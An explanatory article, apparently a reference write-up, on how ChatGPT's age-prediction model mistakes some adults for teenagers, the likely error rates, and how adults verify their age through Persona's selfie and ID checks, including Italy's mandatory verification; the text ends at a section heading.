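# Selfie and ID age checks through Persona for adults whom ChatGPT takes for teenagers

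## Why does ChatGPT ask some adults to prove their age?

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has two versions for personal accounts: a full one for adults and a restricted one for users aged 13 to 17. Since January 2026, OpenAI has sorted accounts between them partly with a statistical model that estimates, from how someone uses an account, whether the user is under 18. Some of the estimates are wrong, so some adults are given the teenage version. They can keep using it, or get the full version back by proving their age to an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie, a government ID or both.

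The terms for these checks are confusing, partly because companies use them loosely. *Age assurance* covers any method of finding out a user's age, from asking for a birth date at sign-up to inspecting a passport. *Age prediction* is OpenAI's name for its own model, which uses account and usage data but no picture of a face. In *facial age estimation*, software estimates a person's age from a picture of their face without identifying them. *Age verification* ordinarily means confirming an age with stronger evidence, such as an official document, but OpenAI uses the term for the whole Persona check, even when Persona takes only a selfie. *Identity verification* establishes who a person is, and OpenAI also uses Persona for that, separately from the age check. OpenAI is inconsistent even in its help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, where it says it receives from Persona a date of birth or "an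 age prediction", presumably meaning an estimate from the selfie.

### From plan to rollout

OpenAI set out the scheme in two posts on 16 September 2025. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), the company said it was working on a long-term system to tell whether someone is over or under 18. OpenAI would send under-18s to a version of ChatGPT without graphic sexual content, and might involve the police in rare cases of acute distress. It also acknowledged that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age.

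In the companion essay, *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described three conflicting principles: the privacy of conversations, the freedom of adults to use the tool as they like, and the protection of minors. He wanted the law to protect these conversations as it protects talks with a doctor or lawyer. For teenagers, he put safety ahead of privacy and freedom. He wrote that OpenAI might ask for an ID in some cases or countries, which he called "a privacy compromise for adults" that he thought worth making.

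In November, adults began to notice that OpenAI took them for minors. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, gathered Reddit and X posts from people who had been told so by email or in-app notice. Some were paying subscribers, and one asked why a credit card wasn't enough to prove their age. Another said they replied to the email that their Google account was more than 18 years old, and OpenAI then corrected their age manually without asking for ID. Such posts are decent evidence that the model was already misjudging adults two months before the official launch, but they can't show how often.

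OpenAI launched age prediction on 20 January 2026 and announced it in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The launch covered ChatGPT's consumer plans everywhere except the European Union, where the model was to follow "in the coming weeks". In May, OpenAI still wrote in *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026), a policy paper for European lawmakers, that age prediction would come to the EU soon. It is unclear exactly when it arrived there. By November 2026 the help page had a special rule for Italy, where Persona may ask for both a selfie and an ID, so Persona was by then checking ages in at least one EU country.

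On 18 August 2026 OpenAI relaunched its under-18 experience as ChatGPT for Teens, with many new features. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in it if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the model estimates that they are under 18. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reported that OpenAI expected to finish the global rollout within two weeks. The date for Australia was 8 September, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). The product is available on free and paid personal plans, so paying for ChatGPT does not exempt an adult.

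### The signals and the default rule

In January OpenAI named four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user has stated. The November 2026 version of the help page adds the general topics a user talks about. Both lists give only examples, and OpenAI does not say how much any signal counts, so an adult can't work out from them why the model picked their account. An adult with a new account who is active after school hours and asks many questions about algebra might resemble a sixteen-year-old on these measures, but this is a guess.

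A stated birth date does not override the age-prediction model. OpenAI describes the prediction as an extra check on what users say about themselves. The prediction can change, so OpenAI may move an account to the teen version after months in the adult one. The owner then receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. Once they have verified it, OpenAI stops running the model on that account. Adults who dislike the profiling therefore have a reason to verify through Persona before their account is moved, although not every account has that option.

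OpenAI's rule is to apply the teenage version of ChatGPT when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. It announced this rule in September 2025 and repeated it in January.

Suppose the model gives each account a probability that its owner is under 18. (OpenAI has not described the procedure in this detail, and the numbers here are only illustrative.) If the company restricted only accounts scoring above 90 per cent, it would restrict few adults but leave many teenagers in the adult version. If it lowered the threshold to 30 per cent, it would catch more teenagers but also restrict every adult who scores between 30 and 90. As long as some adults and some teenagers use ChatGPT in much the same way, no threshold can eliminate both errors. OpenAI has chosen to lean towards restricting too many people. A foreseeable result is misclassified adults, meaning users of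 18 or over whose accounts the model classifies as a teenager's. The Persona check is intended to restore their access to the adult version.

OpenAI says in the European paper that it also defaults to a more protective version for people who use ChatGPT without logging in. It asks lawmakers there to make such a default compulsory for all AI providers, and says that companies should let users appeal against a wrong age decision.

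One argument for guessing age first and asking for documents later is privacy. The European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, said in February 2025 that age assurance should be "the least intrusive possible" (quoted in *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights). A model that works from data OpenAI already holds lets most adults avoid being asked for a selfie or a passport. To do this, however, it analyses the habits of a great many people, now including what they talk about.

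### What a flagged adult loses

The account stays open, and its owner can still use ChatGPT to learn, write and ask questions. The first change is in how ChatGPT handles certain subjects. OpenAI listed these in January: graphic violence and gore, viral challenges that could encourage risky behaviour, sexual, romantic or violent role play, depictions of self-harm, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting or body shaming. An adult novelist mistaken for a teenager loses help with a story that depicts a suicide. Altman wrote that ChatGPT should give adults this help but should refuse to discuss suicide with teenagers, even for creative writing.

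The August relaunch restricted the teenage version further. OpenAI now wants it to avoid all romantic language, avoid making users emotionally reliant on it, and never suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. Constantin quotes Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, telling Engadget that it also should not call itself a friend. The teenage version reminds users to take breaks. It also has "responsible homework reminders", which direct users to Study Mode when they seem to want a shortcut through an assignment. Study Mode offers guiding questions and steps instead of simply answering. Presumably, a university student who is an adult but whom the model misclassifies as a teenager will be sent there too.

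Some features differ as well. The February 2026 German version of OpenAI's comparison for parents, *Starke Sicherheitsvorkehrungen für Jugendliche*, says teenagers cannot connect their electronic health records to ChatGPT. The English version, *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, says eligible teenagers in the United States can, though some health providers may ask for a parent's permission. In Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, safe search is on by default for teenagers and hides explicit links. OpenAI shows no ads in the teenage version, while adults on the free tier or the cheaper Go subscription may see them.

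This description of the product comes from OpenAI. Harrison Dupré reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (2026) that Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, tested the product and found that guardrails did not work as promised. A flagged adult may therefore find the restrictions less consistent than OpenAI's lists suggest. The finding also weakens the case for the trade-off Altman proposed in 2025, in which adults give up some privacy so that teenagers are protected.

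### Teenagers' safety, and the plan for erotica

OpenAI was under legal pressure when it announced the scheme. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide that April, sued the company and Altman. The family alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that the chatbot had contributed to users' deaths, and it had told investors that these were among the top risks to its business. The September posts appeared within weeks of the Raine lawsuit. They do not mention it, but Altman's essay dwells on the situation described in the complaint, a teenager talking to ChatGPT about suicide.

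The second motive was to give adults more freedom. Altman wrote in September that OpenAI used the phrase "Treat our adult users like adults" internally, and his first example was flirtatious talk, which an adult should get on request. In October he announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. Critics included the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the businessman Mark Cuban, who doubted that OpenAI could keep minors out. Altman answered that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to the age limits on R-rated films, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (2025). Such a limit requires checking users' ages, which age prediction was meant to do. When the model went live in January, Reuters reported in *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) that the rollout came as the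 company prepared to allow adult content.

OpenAI postponed its release of erotica from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, and in late March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's summary of that report gives several reasons. Engineers had trouble getting models trained to avoid sexual material to produce it reliably, and training on sexual data led to scenes of bestiality and incest that were hard to filter out. Some investors saw little profit in it relative to the risk, and the age model's error rate made them more uneasy. OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the idea, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

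Gus Hurwitz, a technology law scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that he saw OpenAI's retreat from erotica mainly as a business decision by a company that did not want to alarm investors (*What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means*, 2026). OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding anything.

The Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that in September 2026 the erotic mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT's usual restrictions still applied to requests for erotic content. So an adult who goes through the Persona check gets back the ordinary adult version of ChatGPT, without an erotic mode. Restricting adult content to adults was part of the case for age prediction in the winter of 2025–26, but teenagers' safety has been the more lasting reason,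 since OpenAI published its plan for age prediction a month before Altman announced the erotica and kept expanding the system after dropping the erotica.

### Persona

Persona is the company that checks these adults' ages. Rick Song and Charles Yeh, former engineers at the payments firm Square and the file-storage firm Dropbox, founded it in San Francisco in 2018. It sells identity checks to businesses that want to meet banking rules, stop fraud or, increasingly, keep minors off certain services. In *Announcing Persona’s $200M Series D*, Song (2025) wrote that Persona completed more than 300 million verifications in 2024 and named LinkedIn, OpenAI and Block, Square's parent company, among its customers. Reddit uses Persona for age checks in the United Kingdom.

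The $200 million in Song's title came from a funding round that two venture capital firms, Founders Fund and Ribbit Capital, led in spring 2025. BOND, Coatue, First Round and Index Ventures also took part. The round valued Persona at $2 billion, according to Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that advised it on the deal. Its valuation in 2021 was $1.5 billion. Founders Fund has drawn attention because its co-founder Peter Thiel also co-founded Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for police forces and intelligence agencies. Song denies that Persona has any working relationship with Palantir. Questions about Persona increased in February 2026, when a security researcher found some of its code exposed online and the messaging service Discord said it would end its trial of the company's age checks.

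## How often does ChatGPT take adults for teenagers?

OpenAI has not published the rate. It acknowledges on its help page that age prediction "is not perfect" but doesn't elaborate. When OpenAI launched the model in January 2026, it promised to improve the model's accuracy over time but didn't say how accurate it was at launch. In August, Robbie Torney, who heads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, complained in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that the company had not disclosed how often the model takes adults for minors or minors for adults.

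OpenAI has begun to publish some tests of teenagers' safety in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models. The tests cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* (2026). They check how ChatGPT answers a teenager, not whether OpenAI has put the right people in the teenage version.

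OpenAI presumably has its own figures. Fidji Simo, its CEO of Applications, said at a briefing that the company was testing the model in certain countries to see whether it could find teenagers without misidentifying adults, according to *OpenAI aims to perfect age-prediction before launching adult mode in ChatGPT* (2026). Such a test needs accounts whose owners' ages OpenAI already knows, and it would show how often the model misses teenagers and how often it mistakes adults for them.

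### The 12 per cent figure

The only error rate reported in the press is for minors taken for adults. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had at one point made this mistake about 12 per cent of the time, a figure repeated in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. That figure doesn't measure how often the system takes adults for minors. A model that misses 12 per cent of minors might wrongly flag one adult in a hundred or one in five, depending on how well it separates the two groups and where OpenAI sets the threshold.

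Both outlets applied the 12 per cent rate to an estimate of about 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, and concluded that millions of minors could have got into erotic chats. Multiplying the two figures gives 12 million, which is probably too high because OpenAI puts teenagers who state their real age into the teenage version whatever the model predicts. Neither outlet explains when OpenAI measured the rate, or on which users, so it may well have changed since. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. Engadget does not report which standards OpenAI meant.

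A later test also looked for minors whom ChatGPT takes for adults. For its assessment of ChatGPT for Teens, Common Sense Media (2026) had testers pose as young adolescents on several accounts with a stated age of 19. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, in more than 160 chats, both during and after school hours. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission, and eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its replies, but OpenAI didn't move any of the accounts to the teenage version.

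Several accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area can't establish a rate, and testers working from personas may not use ChatGPT quite as children do. The result is still relevant to adults. OpenAI says it applies the teenage version when it is unsure of someone's age, and an account with a stated age of 19 whose owner claims to be 13 seems a clear case for doubt. Perhaps the model needs more than a week of activity, or perhaps it gives a lot of weight to a stated adult age. If stated age does carry that much weight, an adult birth date on file offers some protection against being flagged, though evidently not enough for everyone.

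### What the complaints can show

Most evidence that OpenAI misclassifies adults comes from the adults themselves. PiunikaWeb (2025) collected their reports two months before the official launch, and more followed in January. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes "more than a few" adult subscribers stuck in the teenage version. The article suggests that new accounts, late-night use or questions on teenage topics might trigger the error, even for long-standing subscribers to the expensive Pro plan. The guess is reasonable given the signals OpenAI has named, but nobody outside the company has tested it.

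Some of the posts are weak evidence that ChatGPT takes adults for teenagers. One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar threatened to cancel "if" OpenAI asked for a selfie, so OpenAI had apparently not asked yet. Another called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies". Both object to the policy without establishing that the model got the writer's age wrong. A few of the people who complain of being mistaken for teenagers may in fact be teenagers.

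Even reliable user reports would not give a rate, which requires a count of all misclassified adults and a count of all adult users. Annoyed people post about it, but someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets may never run into a restriction and may ignore the email. The user base is also so large that very different error rates could each produce a great many Reddit threads, and a reader could not tell from the threads which rate was right. Common Sense Media cites more than 1 billion weekly users in September 2026, and subtracting the 100 million or so under-18s leaves roughly 900 million adults. If the model flagged one adult in a thousand, that would be 900,000 people. If it flagged one in fifty, it would be 18 million.

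### A hypothetical million accounts

Suppose OpenAI runs the model on 1,000,000 accounts, 10 per cent of which belong to minors, and the model catches 90 per cent of the minors and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the adults. The 90 and 2 per cent figures are invented, but the 10 per cent is close to public estimates of the share of minors among ChatGPT's users.

The model then flags 90,000 of the 100,000 minors and 18,000 of the 900,000 adults, so one in six of the 108,000 flagged accounts belongs to an adult. If only 5 per cent of the accounts belonged to minors and the model had the same error rates, it would flag 45,000 minors and 19,000 adults, and adults would make up about 30 per cent of the flagged accounts.

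The share rises because there are half as many minors to catch, while the pool of adults has grown slightly and the model still flags 2 per cent of it. In general, if *p* is the share of accounts that belong to minors, *c* the fraction of minors the model catches and *f* the fraction of adults it flags, then

adults' share of flagged accounts = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*].

If ChatGPT still flagged 90 per cent of minors and 2 per cent of adults, adults would make up half of the flagged accounts once minors fell to about 2.2 per cent of all accounts. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. When a test looks for something rare, even a good test can produce many false alarms for each true one.

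The lower share may be nearer to OpenAI's situation, because the model doesn't need to find teenagers who give their real age. If half of the 100,000 minors in the first case do so, the model has to find the other 50,000 among 950,000 accounts. It flags 45,000 of them and the same 18,000 adults, so adults make up about 29 per cent of the accounts it flags.

An individual adult's risk of being taken for a teenager stays at 2 per cent throughout. Someone who learned that 30 per cent of flagged accounts belonged to adults might think that OpenAI was misjudging nearly a third of its adult users, when in this example it misjudges one in fifty. A company could also make the problem look smaller than it is by advertising the 2 per cent without saying how many people that is.

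### Where to set the threshold

OpenAI prefers the teenage version when it is unsure of a user's age, which in effect lowers the threshold for flagging an account. A lower threshold might, for instance, raise the share of minors flagged from 90 to 95 per cent and the share of adults flagged from 2 to 5 per cent. In the first example, OpenAI would then protect 5,000 more minors and restrict 27,000 more adults, or more than five additional adults for each additional minor.

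| Hypothetical case, 1,000,000 accounts | Minors flagged | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults' share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 18,000 | 17% |
| 5% minors | 45,000 | 5,000 | 19,000 | 30% |
| 10% minors, lower threshold | 95,000 | 5,000 | 45,000 | 32% |

Lowering the threshold usually misclassifies more adults for each additional teenager identified, because the model identifies the obvious teenagers first. A twelve-year-old asking about fractions is easy to distinguish from a pensioner asking about annuities. Fast Company's *OpenAI's delayed 'adult mode' underscores the challenges of age-gating AI* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a 16-year-old at high school and a 19-year-old at college talk to ChatGPT about similar things. If most errors occur in cases like this, they mainly affect young adults, and an average error rate of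 2 per cent could mean 20 per cent among 19-year-olds and close to zero among 50-year-olds. A useful disclosure from OpenAI would therefore break the rate down by age.

### Repeated predictions

ChatGPT may take an adult for a teenager even after judging them correctly, because OpenAI updates its predictions. A new prediction might be wrong because the person's habits have changed, for instance if a parent has started using the account to help with a child's homework. It might also be wrong because the model has changed. OpenAI said in January that it would keep refining the model as it learned which signals improve accuracy, so the model could classify an adult near the threshold as a teenager even if they hadn't done anything differently.

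Repeated predictions also make an adult's chance of ever being flagged higher than the chance on any one occasion. If the model made a fresh prediction each month and had an independent 2 per cent chance of error each time, it would flag about 21 per cent of adults at least once in a year. The real errors are surely not independent, because the model would tend to flag the same borderline people repeatedly, so at that error rate the yearly figure would lie somewhere between 2 and 21 per cent. OpenAI does not disclose how often it updates a prediction. It exempts accounts that have passed the Persona check, so those adults are not flagged again.

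A teenager's account can also move to the adult version by mistake. When this happens, OpenAI advises parents to talk to their teenager about verifying their age, which parents can't do for them.

### Is the trade worth it?

OpenAI ranks teenagers' safety above privacy and freedom when they conflict, so it accepts misclassifying more adults in order to miss fewer teenagers. It also presents the effect on adults as small and temporary. Their accounts keep working, and OpenAI promised in January that they would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access.

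Another argument for leaning toward the teen version is that a teenager wrongly placed in the adult version mostly has a reason to keep quiet, so the error can last for years, whereas a misclassified adult has a reason to get the mistake corrected. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay and is otherwise critical of the launch, told Engadget that protective default settings work far better than tools parents must find and switch on. He was talking about parental controls, but the same reasoning applies to a default that does not depend on a teenager's cooperation.

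Adults who object dispute that the burden is small. As TechRadar puts it, the extra click bothers them less than being misread by a chatbot and then having to hand over more personal details to correct the mistake. OpenAI's January promise also now has conditions. Its help page still says that adults whom an updated prediction has moved out of the adult version can verify at any time, but it tells everyone else to check whether their account offers the option. An adult whom OpenAI placed in the teenage version from the start may therefore lack the quick remedy that the company's case relies on.

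Child-safety advocates have the opposite complaint, that OpenAI catches too few teenagers. Torney told Engadget that the system doesn't detect "anywhere near 100 percent" of them. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky asked how well it finds those who gave a false age or are logged out. The Next Web asked how many under-18s the system catches and how many then get out of the restrictions. Answers to these questions would not show how many adults OpenAI restricts by mistake. OpenAI could provide a minimum for that number by publishing how many flagged users later proved they were 18 or over.

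Both sets of critics can be right, since a model can miss many teenagers and take many adults for teenagers at the same threshold. A more accurate model would help with both problems, and better evidence of age might too. Writing for Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, Fowler (2026) argues in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that OpenAI must either identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks before it gives people access. If everyone were checked first, far fewer adults would depend on the model's guess, but hundreds of millions of them would have to prove their age, including all those whom the model now gets right.

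## What must an adult do to be verified?

An updated age prediction can move an adult from the adult version of ChatGPT into ChatGPT for Teens. An adult in Canada, for example, can ignore the email and the prompt to verify their age, because OpenAI doesn't require verification for the teenage version. Users who see a separate notice that verification is compulsory, as people in Italy do, must verify their age.

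If the student wants the adult version back, she opens Settings, then Account, then Age, which shows her age category but doesn't let her edit a birth date. She selects Verify age and completes Persona's steps in a browser or in the iPhone or Android app. She then returns to ChatGPT, and if Persona has confirmed that she is 18 or over, OpenAI lifts the restrictions. OpenAI says the change may take "a short time" to apply fully but doesn't specify how long.

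Persona may ask an adult for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI spells out the rule only for Italy, where Persona may ask for both, so users elsewhere have to start the check to find out what they need. In November 2025 PiunikaWeb described an ID upload plus a selfie, while in early 2026 IT Brief UK described a selfie or an ID. OpenAI's January 2026 announcement mentioned only the selfie.

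### Accepted IDs, and what to do without a camera

Commonly accepted IDs include passports, driver's licences, state or provincial ID cards, national ID cards, residency permits and employment authorization cards. The list varies by country, and Persona shows it during the check. The document must be government-issued, valid and easy to read, and it must show the holder's full name, date of birth and a clear photo of their face. A university card isn't accepted, and neither is a birth certificate, which has no photo.

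An adult may cover ID numbers, such as a Social Security number, before she uploads the picture of her ID, but her name has to stay visible. OpenAI doesn't mention the address printed on many driver's licences. Covering it should be acceptable, since the picture doesn't have to show it, but OpenAI explicitly permits covering only numbers. Covering the expiry date would be unwise, because the ID has to be valid.

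A user whose computer has no camera can switch to another device. According to OpenAI, someone who can't take a selfie at all can use a government ID instead. This weakens the check, because Persona then has no live face to compare with the photo on the ID. OpenAI does not say whether the exception also applies in Italy.

### How Persona handles a selfie

Persona publishes fairly detailed descriptions of its products, but it writes them for all its business customers. According to Persona's *Government ID Verification configurations*, each customer chooses its own settings, including which checks a user must pass and which countries' documents count. OpenAI has not published its settings. Persona's descriptions show what its software can do with a user's selfie and ID, but only some of those features are confirmed for ChatGPT.

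Before taking a picture, Persona's software measures the lighting, the blur and the size of the face, and tells the user to move or find better light if necessary. Once the quality is good enough, it captures the image and sends it to Persona's servers, where a convolutional neural network, a type of model widely used to analyse images, estimates the user's age.

The liveness check tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, to guard against users holding up a photo of someone older. Persona's *Selfie Verification*, the product that matches a face to an ID, takes three pictures by default, with the user looking straight ahead, left and right, and a single printed photo can't show all three views. Persona's customers can choose to require only the frontal picture. For the separate age-estimation product, Persona's *Selfie age estimation* says that several frames are analyzed, which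 may expose manipulation that a single frame would hide. OpenAI tells users only to take "a real-time photo" of their face, which would fit either arrangement.

A liveness check doesn't establish whose face is in front of the camera. Persona's chief executive, Song, lists common tricks in *Performance learnings from deployed age assurance technologies*, a set of slides on the US Federal Trade Commission's website. In one, a minor hands the device to a parent under false pretences and lets the parent take the selfie. Because the parent is a live adult, they would probably pass a check based only on a selfie. Song recommends warning parents clearly what the selfie is for.

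### From selfie to ID

Persona's customers decide what happens after the estimate. They can set the minimum estimated age above the legal limit, and Persona generally recommends a buffer of 2.5 to 3 years. For a limit of 18, only people estimated to be at least 20.5 or 21 would pass. The 22-year-old student would not pass if the software estimated her age at 20, even though that is over 18.

The customer can then ask her for ID. Persona's *Verifying Age* recommends starting with the easier method and asking for a document only where necessary, for example when a person's estimated age is 18.1 and the limit is 18. Song rates both methods "high" for the confidence they give that an adult is an adult, but rates the selfie as easier to use. He sells both, so this is a vendor's judgement, though it is based on many deployments.

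It is unclear whether OpenAI escalates in this way. It says that whether a user can verify by selfie, ID or both depends on the country, and does not mention borderline estimates. It has published neither its pass mark nor its buffer. This matters to young adults, who are the most likely to fall just under a pass mark. The student could verify her age with her passport if OpenAI escalates, but otherwise she might be refused because her face looks too young and have no obvious next step.

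### How Persona reads an ID

Persona's software first checks that the picture shows the whole document and isn't blurred. It then makes a standardised copy of the image and reads the text from it. Persona's *Understanding Government ID Verification results* lists the details read from an American driver's licence: name, birth date, address, identification and document numbers, and dates of issue and expiry. The birth date gives the person's age, so no estimate or buffer is needed.

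A birth date is useful only if the document is genuine, so the software then looks for signs that someone has edited the picture and examines security features such as watermarks and holograms (Persona, 2023). It also checks the expiry date and the barcode.

Persona lets its customer mark each check as required or optional. If a required check fails, the whole attempt fails, but Persona only records the result of an optional one. In one of Persona's worked examples, a driver's licence goes through ten required checks. Six succeed, three don't apply and one fails, so the licence fails. An adult with a genuine ID can be refused over one failed check if the customer has set strict rules.

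According to Persona's *What are Verification Checks?*, the optional "Repeat" check looks for the same ID details and portrait on other accounts with the same Persona customer. If OpenAI required it, an adult with two ChatGPT accounts might verify one and fail on the other. But it would also stop an 18-year-old from verifying all their younger friends, which is a good reason to use it. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it uses the check.

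In the last step, Persona compares the selfie with the portrait on the ID, because a genuine ID may belong to someone else. This is one of the few checks that OpenAI confirms for ChatGPT. Song says that borrowing an older acquaintance's ID is another common trick, and recommends making users prove that the ID is theirs.

| Step | What Persona offers its customers | What OpenAI confirms for ChatGPT |
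|---|---|---|
| Liveness check | One picture or three poses; analysis of several frames | A live selfie, by phone or webcam |
| Estimate from the selfie | Adjustable pass mark and buffer | No pass mark or buffer published |
| Escalation to an ID | For estimates near the limit, if the customer wants it | Selfie, ID or both, depending on the country |
| Document check | Required and optional checks, chosen by the customer | The ID must be valid, with a legible name, birth date and photo |
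| Face match | Selfie compared with the ID portrait | Yes, but a user who can't take a selfie may use an ID |

### When the check fails

Many checks fail for reasons unrelated to age. Persona's *Understanding Selfie Verification results* separates checks that catch likely fraud from those that catch poor submissions, and a poor submission isn't necessarily a sign of fraud. The University of Michigan, which uses Persona to identify its members, advises them in *Succeeding with Persona ID Verification* to use a stable connection, keep the whole ID or face in the frame, and avoid having windows or lamps behind them. The same advice should help ChatGPT users.

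The message "Unfortunately, your age could not be verified. Please try again later." can appear when someone cancels the check, so it may not mean that Persona has judged them too young. Someone who cancelled can start again. If the message ends with an instruction to contact support, the user may have reached the limit of unsuccessful attempts, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*. OpenAI doesn't reveal how many attempts it allows, so a wrongly refused adult is better off switching to an ID, if Persona offers that option, before trying the selfie again.

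On Android the verification screen sometimes closes before the user has finished. OpenAI recommends updating ChatGPT and the browser and allowing access to the camera. If that doesn't work, it recommends signing in to the same account in a web browser.

An unsuccessful check can leave all the teenage restrictions in place. Where age verification is compulsory, OpenAI may restrict access to the account until the user completes the check.

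It is unclear how much support staff can do once an adult has run out of attempts. OpenAI promises help with "completing verification", but its current instructions don't include the option of having a person decide on other evidence. The subscriber whose age OpenAI corrected by email in November 2025 did get such a decision. *The broken OpenAI Persona Identity Verification*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, describes problems with the company's separate identity check, which may not work as well as the age check. After a failed attempt, the link expired, the refresh button didn't produce a new one, and support staff told users they could not verify anyone manually.

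Users also had technical problems before Persona, when OpenAI used another age-checking company, Yoti. In an undated forum thread, *ChatGPT Age verification issue*, a user reported scanning their face and then uploading an ID, but being returned to the start each time. ChatGPT prompted them to verify again every day. Another user reported the same problem.

### Who can't use the check?

In January 2026, OpenAI promised that adults mistakenly placed in the teenage version "will always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age and could start at any time from their settings. By November, its help page on age prediction opened with a notice that availability "varies by account".

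The limit on who can verify seems to have come in the second half of the year. In a summer 2026 version of its guide to turning 18, OpenAI told parents to have their teenager open the account settings and select Verify age. The later version, *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, adds the condition "If Verify age is available" and notes that not every account has the option. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT for Teens is live* explained the procedure on 19 August without mentioning any limit on eligibility, which is weak evidence that there wasn't one yet.

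The Canadian student can still verify her age at any time because an updated prediction moved her out of the adult version. She could not be sure of this if the model had taken her for a teenager from the start, or if she had ended up in the teenage version by mistyping her birth year when she signed up. Adults in those situations may be unable to verify, but OpenAI has not published a list of ineligible accounts or its reason for excluding them, so it is impossible to say which of these adults are excluded, or how many.

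Because of a fault in the mobile apps, ChatGPT currently shows "Verify age" on some phones even when the account is ineligible. OpenAI says it will remove the option from those accounts, so the fix will not make them eligible. For now, users can reliably test whether an account is eligible by signing in through a web browser and opening the age verification page. If Persona's check starts, the account is eligible.

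Some adults who already have the adult version of ChatGPT can't verify their age to stop OpenAI's age predictions. IT Brief UK reported in early 2026 that users could verify in advance for this purpose, and OpenAI still suggests it to people who object to the profiling, if the option appears in their settings. But OpenAI hides the option from users it has already identified as adults, who must include most of the people who might want it. They can instead email the company's privacy team to object to the use of their data for age prediction.

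An adult without access to the check may also leave the teenage version by waiting. If OpenAI's systems later identify the account holder as 18 or older, the account moves automatically, with about a week's notice. OpenAI is introducing these moves gradually and only for eligible accounts. The adult can't trigger the move or know how long it will take.

Other adults have a verification button but can't complete Persona's check. Someone without an accepted photo ID can only use the selfie, which isn't enough in countries where Persona requires an ID. The only alternative OpenAI names for them is contacting support.

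### Italy

In Italy, for legal reasons, users must complete the check to keep their accounts. OpenAI's *Oops! You do not have an account because it has been deleted* gives them 60 days to do so. In an earlier email, quoted in the forum thread *Account disabled*, the company counted the 60 days from the day the user signed up. OpenAI now tells users to follow the deadline in their own notice.

While the account is active, the check runs through Persona, and an adult who passes gets the same benefits as anywhere else. If the user misses the deadline, OpenAI deactivates the account until they complete verification. A deactivated account can be recovered, unlike one its owner has deleted. The person who started the *Account disabled* thread had received the email but couldn't find out how to verify. Another forum member suggested that opening a new account might be faster. According to OpenAI's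 instructions in July 2026, people who had lost the link still had to ask support to resend it or restart the process.

Recovering a deactivated account has since become easier. The user can try to sign in and select "Verify your age" on the deactivation screen, or restart the check through Stripe, a payments company that also verifies identities. The Stripe route doesn't require signing in or finding the original email message, but it does require the email address of the OpenAI account. Someone who signed up with Apple's Hide My Email has to enter the relay address Apple created for them, which they may never have looked at.

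Adults verify their own age, while users aged 13 to 17 need a parent or guardian to do it, according to OpenAI's *My account was deactivated because I didn't verify my age in time*. Processing may take a few days and the confirmation email may be delayed, so the user has to keep trying to sign in. If the page or document upload fails, OpenAI suggests trying again later or using a valid, unexpired ID.

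The Stripe check restores access but doesn't change the age status that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT for Teens. Suppose an Italian adult in the teenage version misses the 60-day deadline and then proves through Stripe that they are 40. They get their account back, but the teenage restrictions stay on until they also verify with Persona. An adult who completes Persona's check before the deadline has to verify only once.

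## How accurate is an age estimated from a selfie?

When an adult sends Persona only a selfie, the result depends on the age that software estimates from it. In a 2025 Australian trial, estimates for people aged 18 to 20 were wrong by about a year and a half on average. With the pass mark set at 18, the software refused 30 per cent of them but nobody aged 25 or over. The youngest adults, for whom selfies work worst, may also be the ones ChatGPT most often mistakes for teenagers.

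### From a picture to a number

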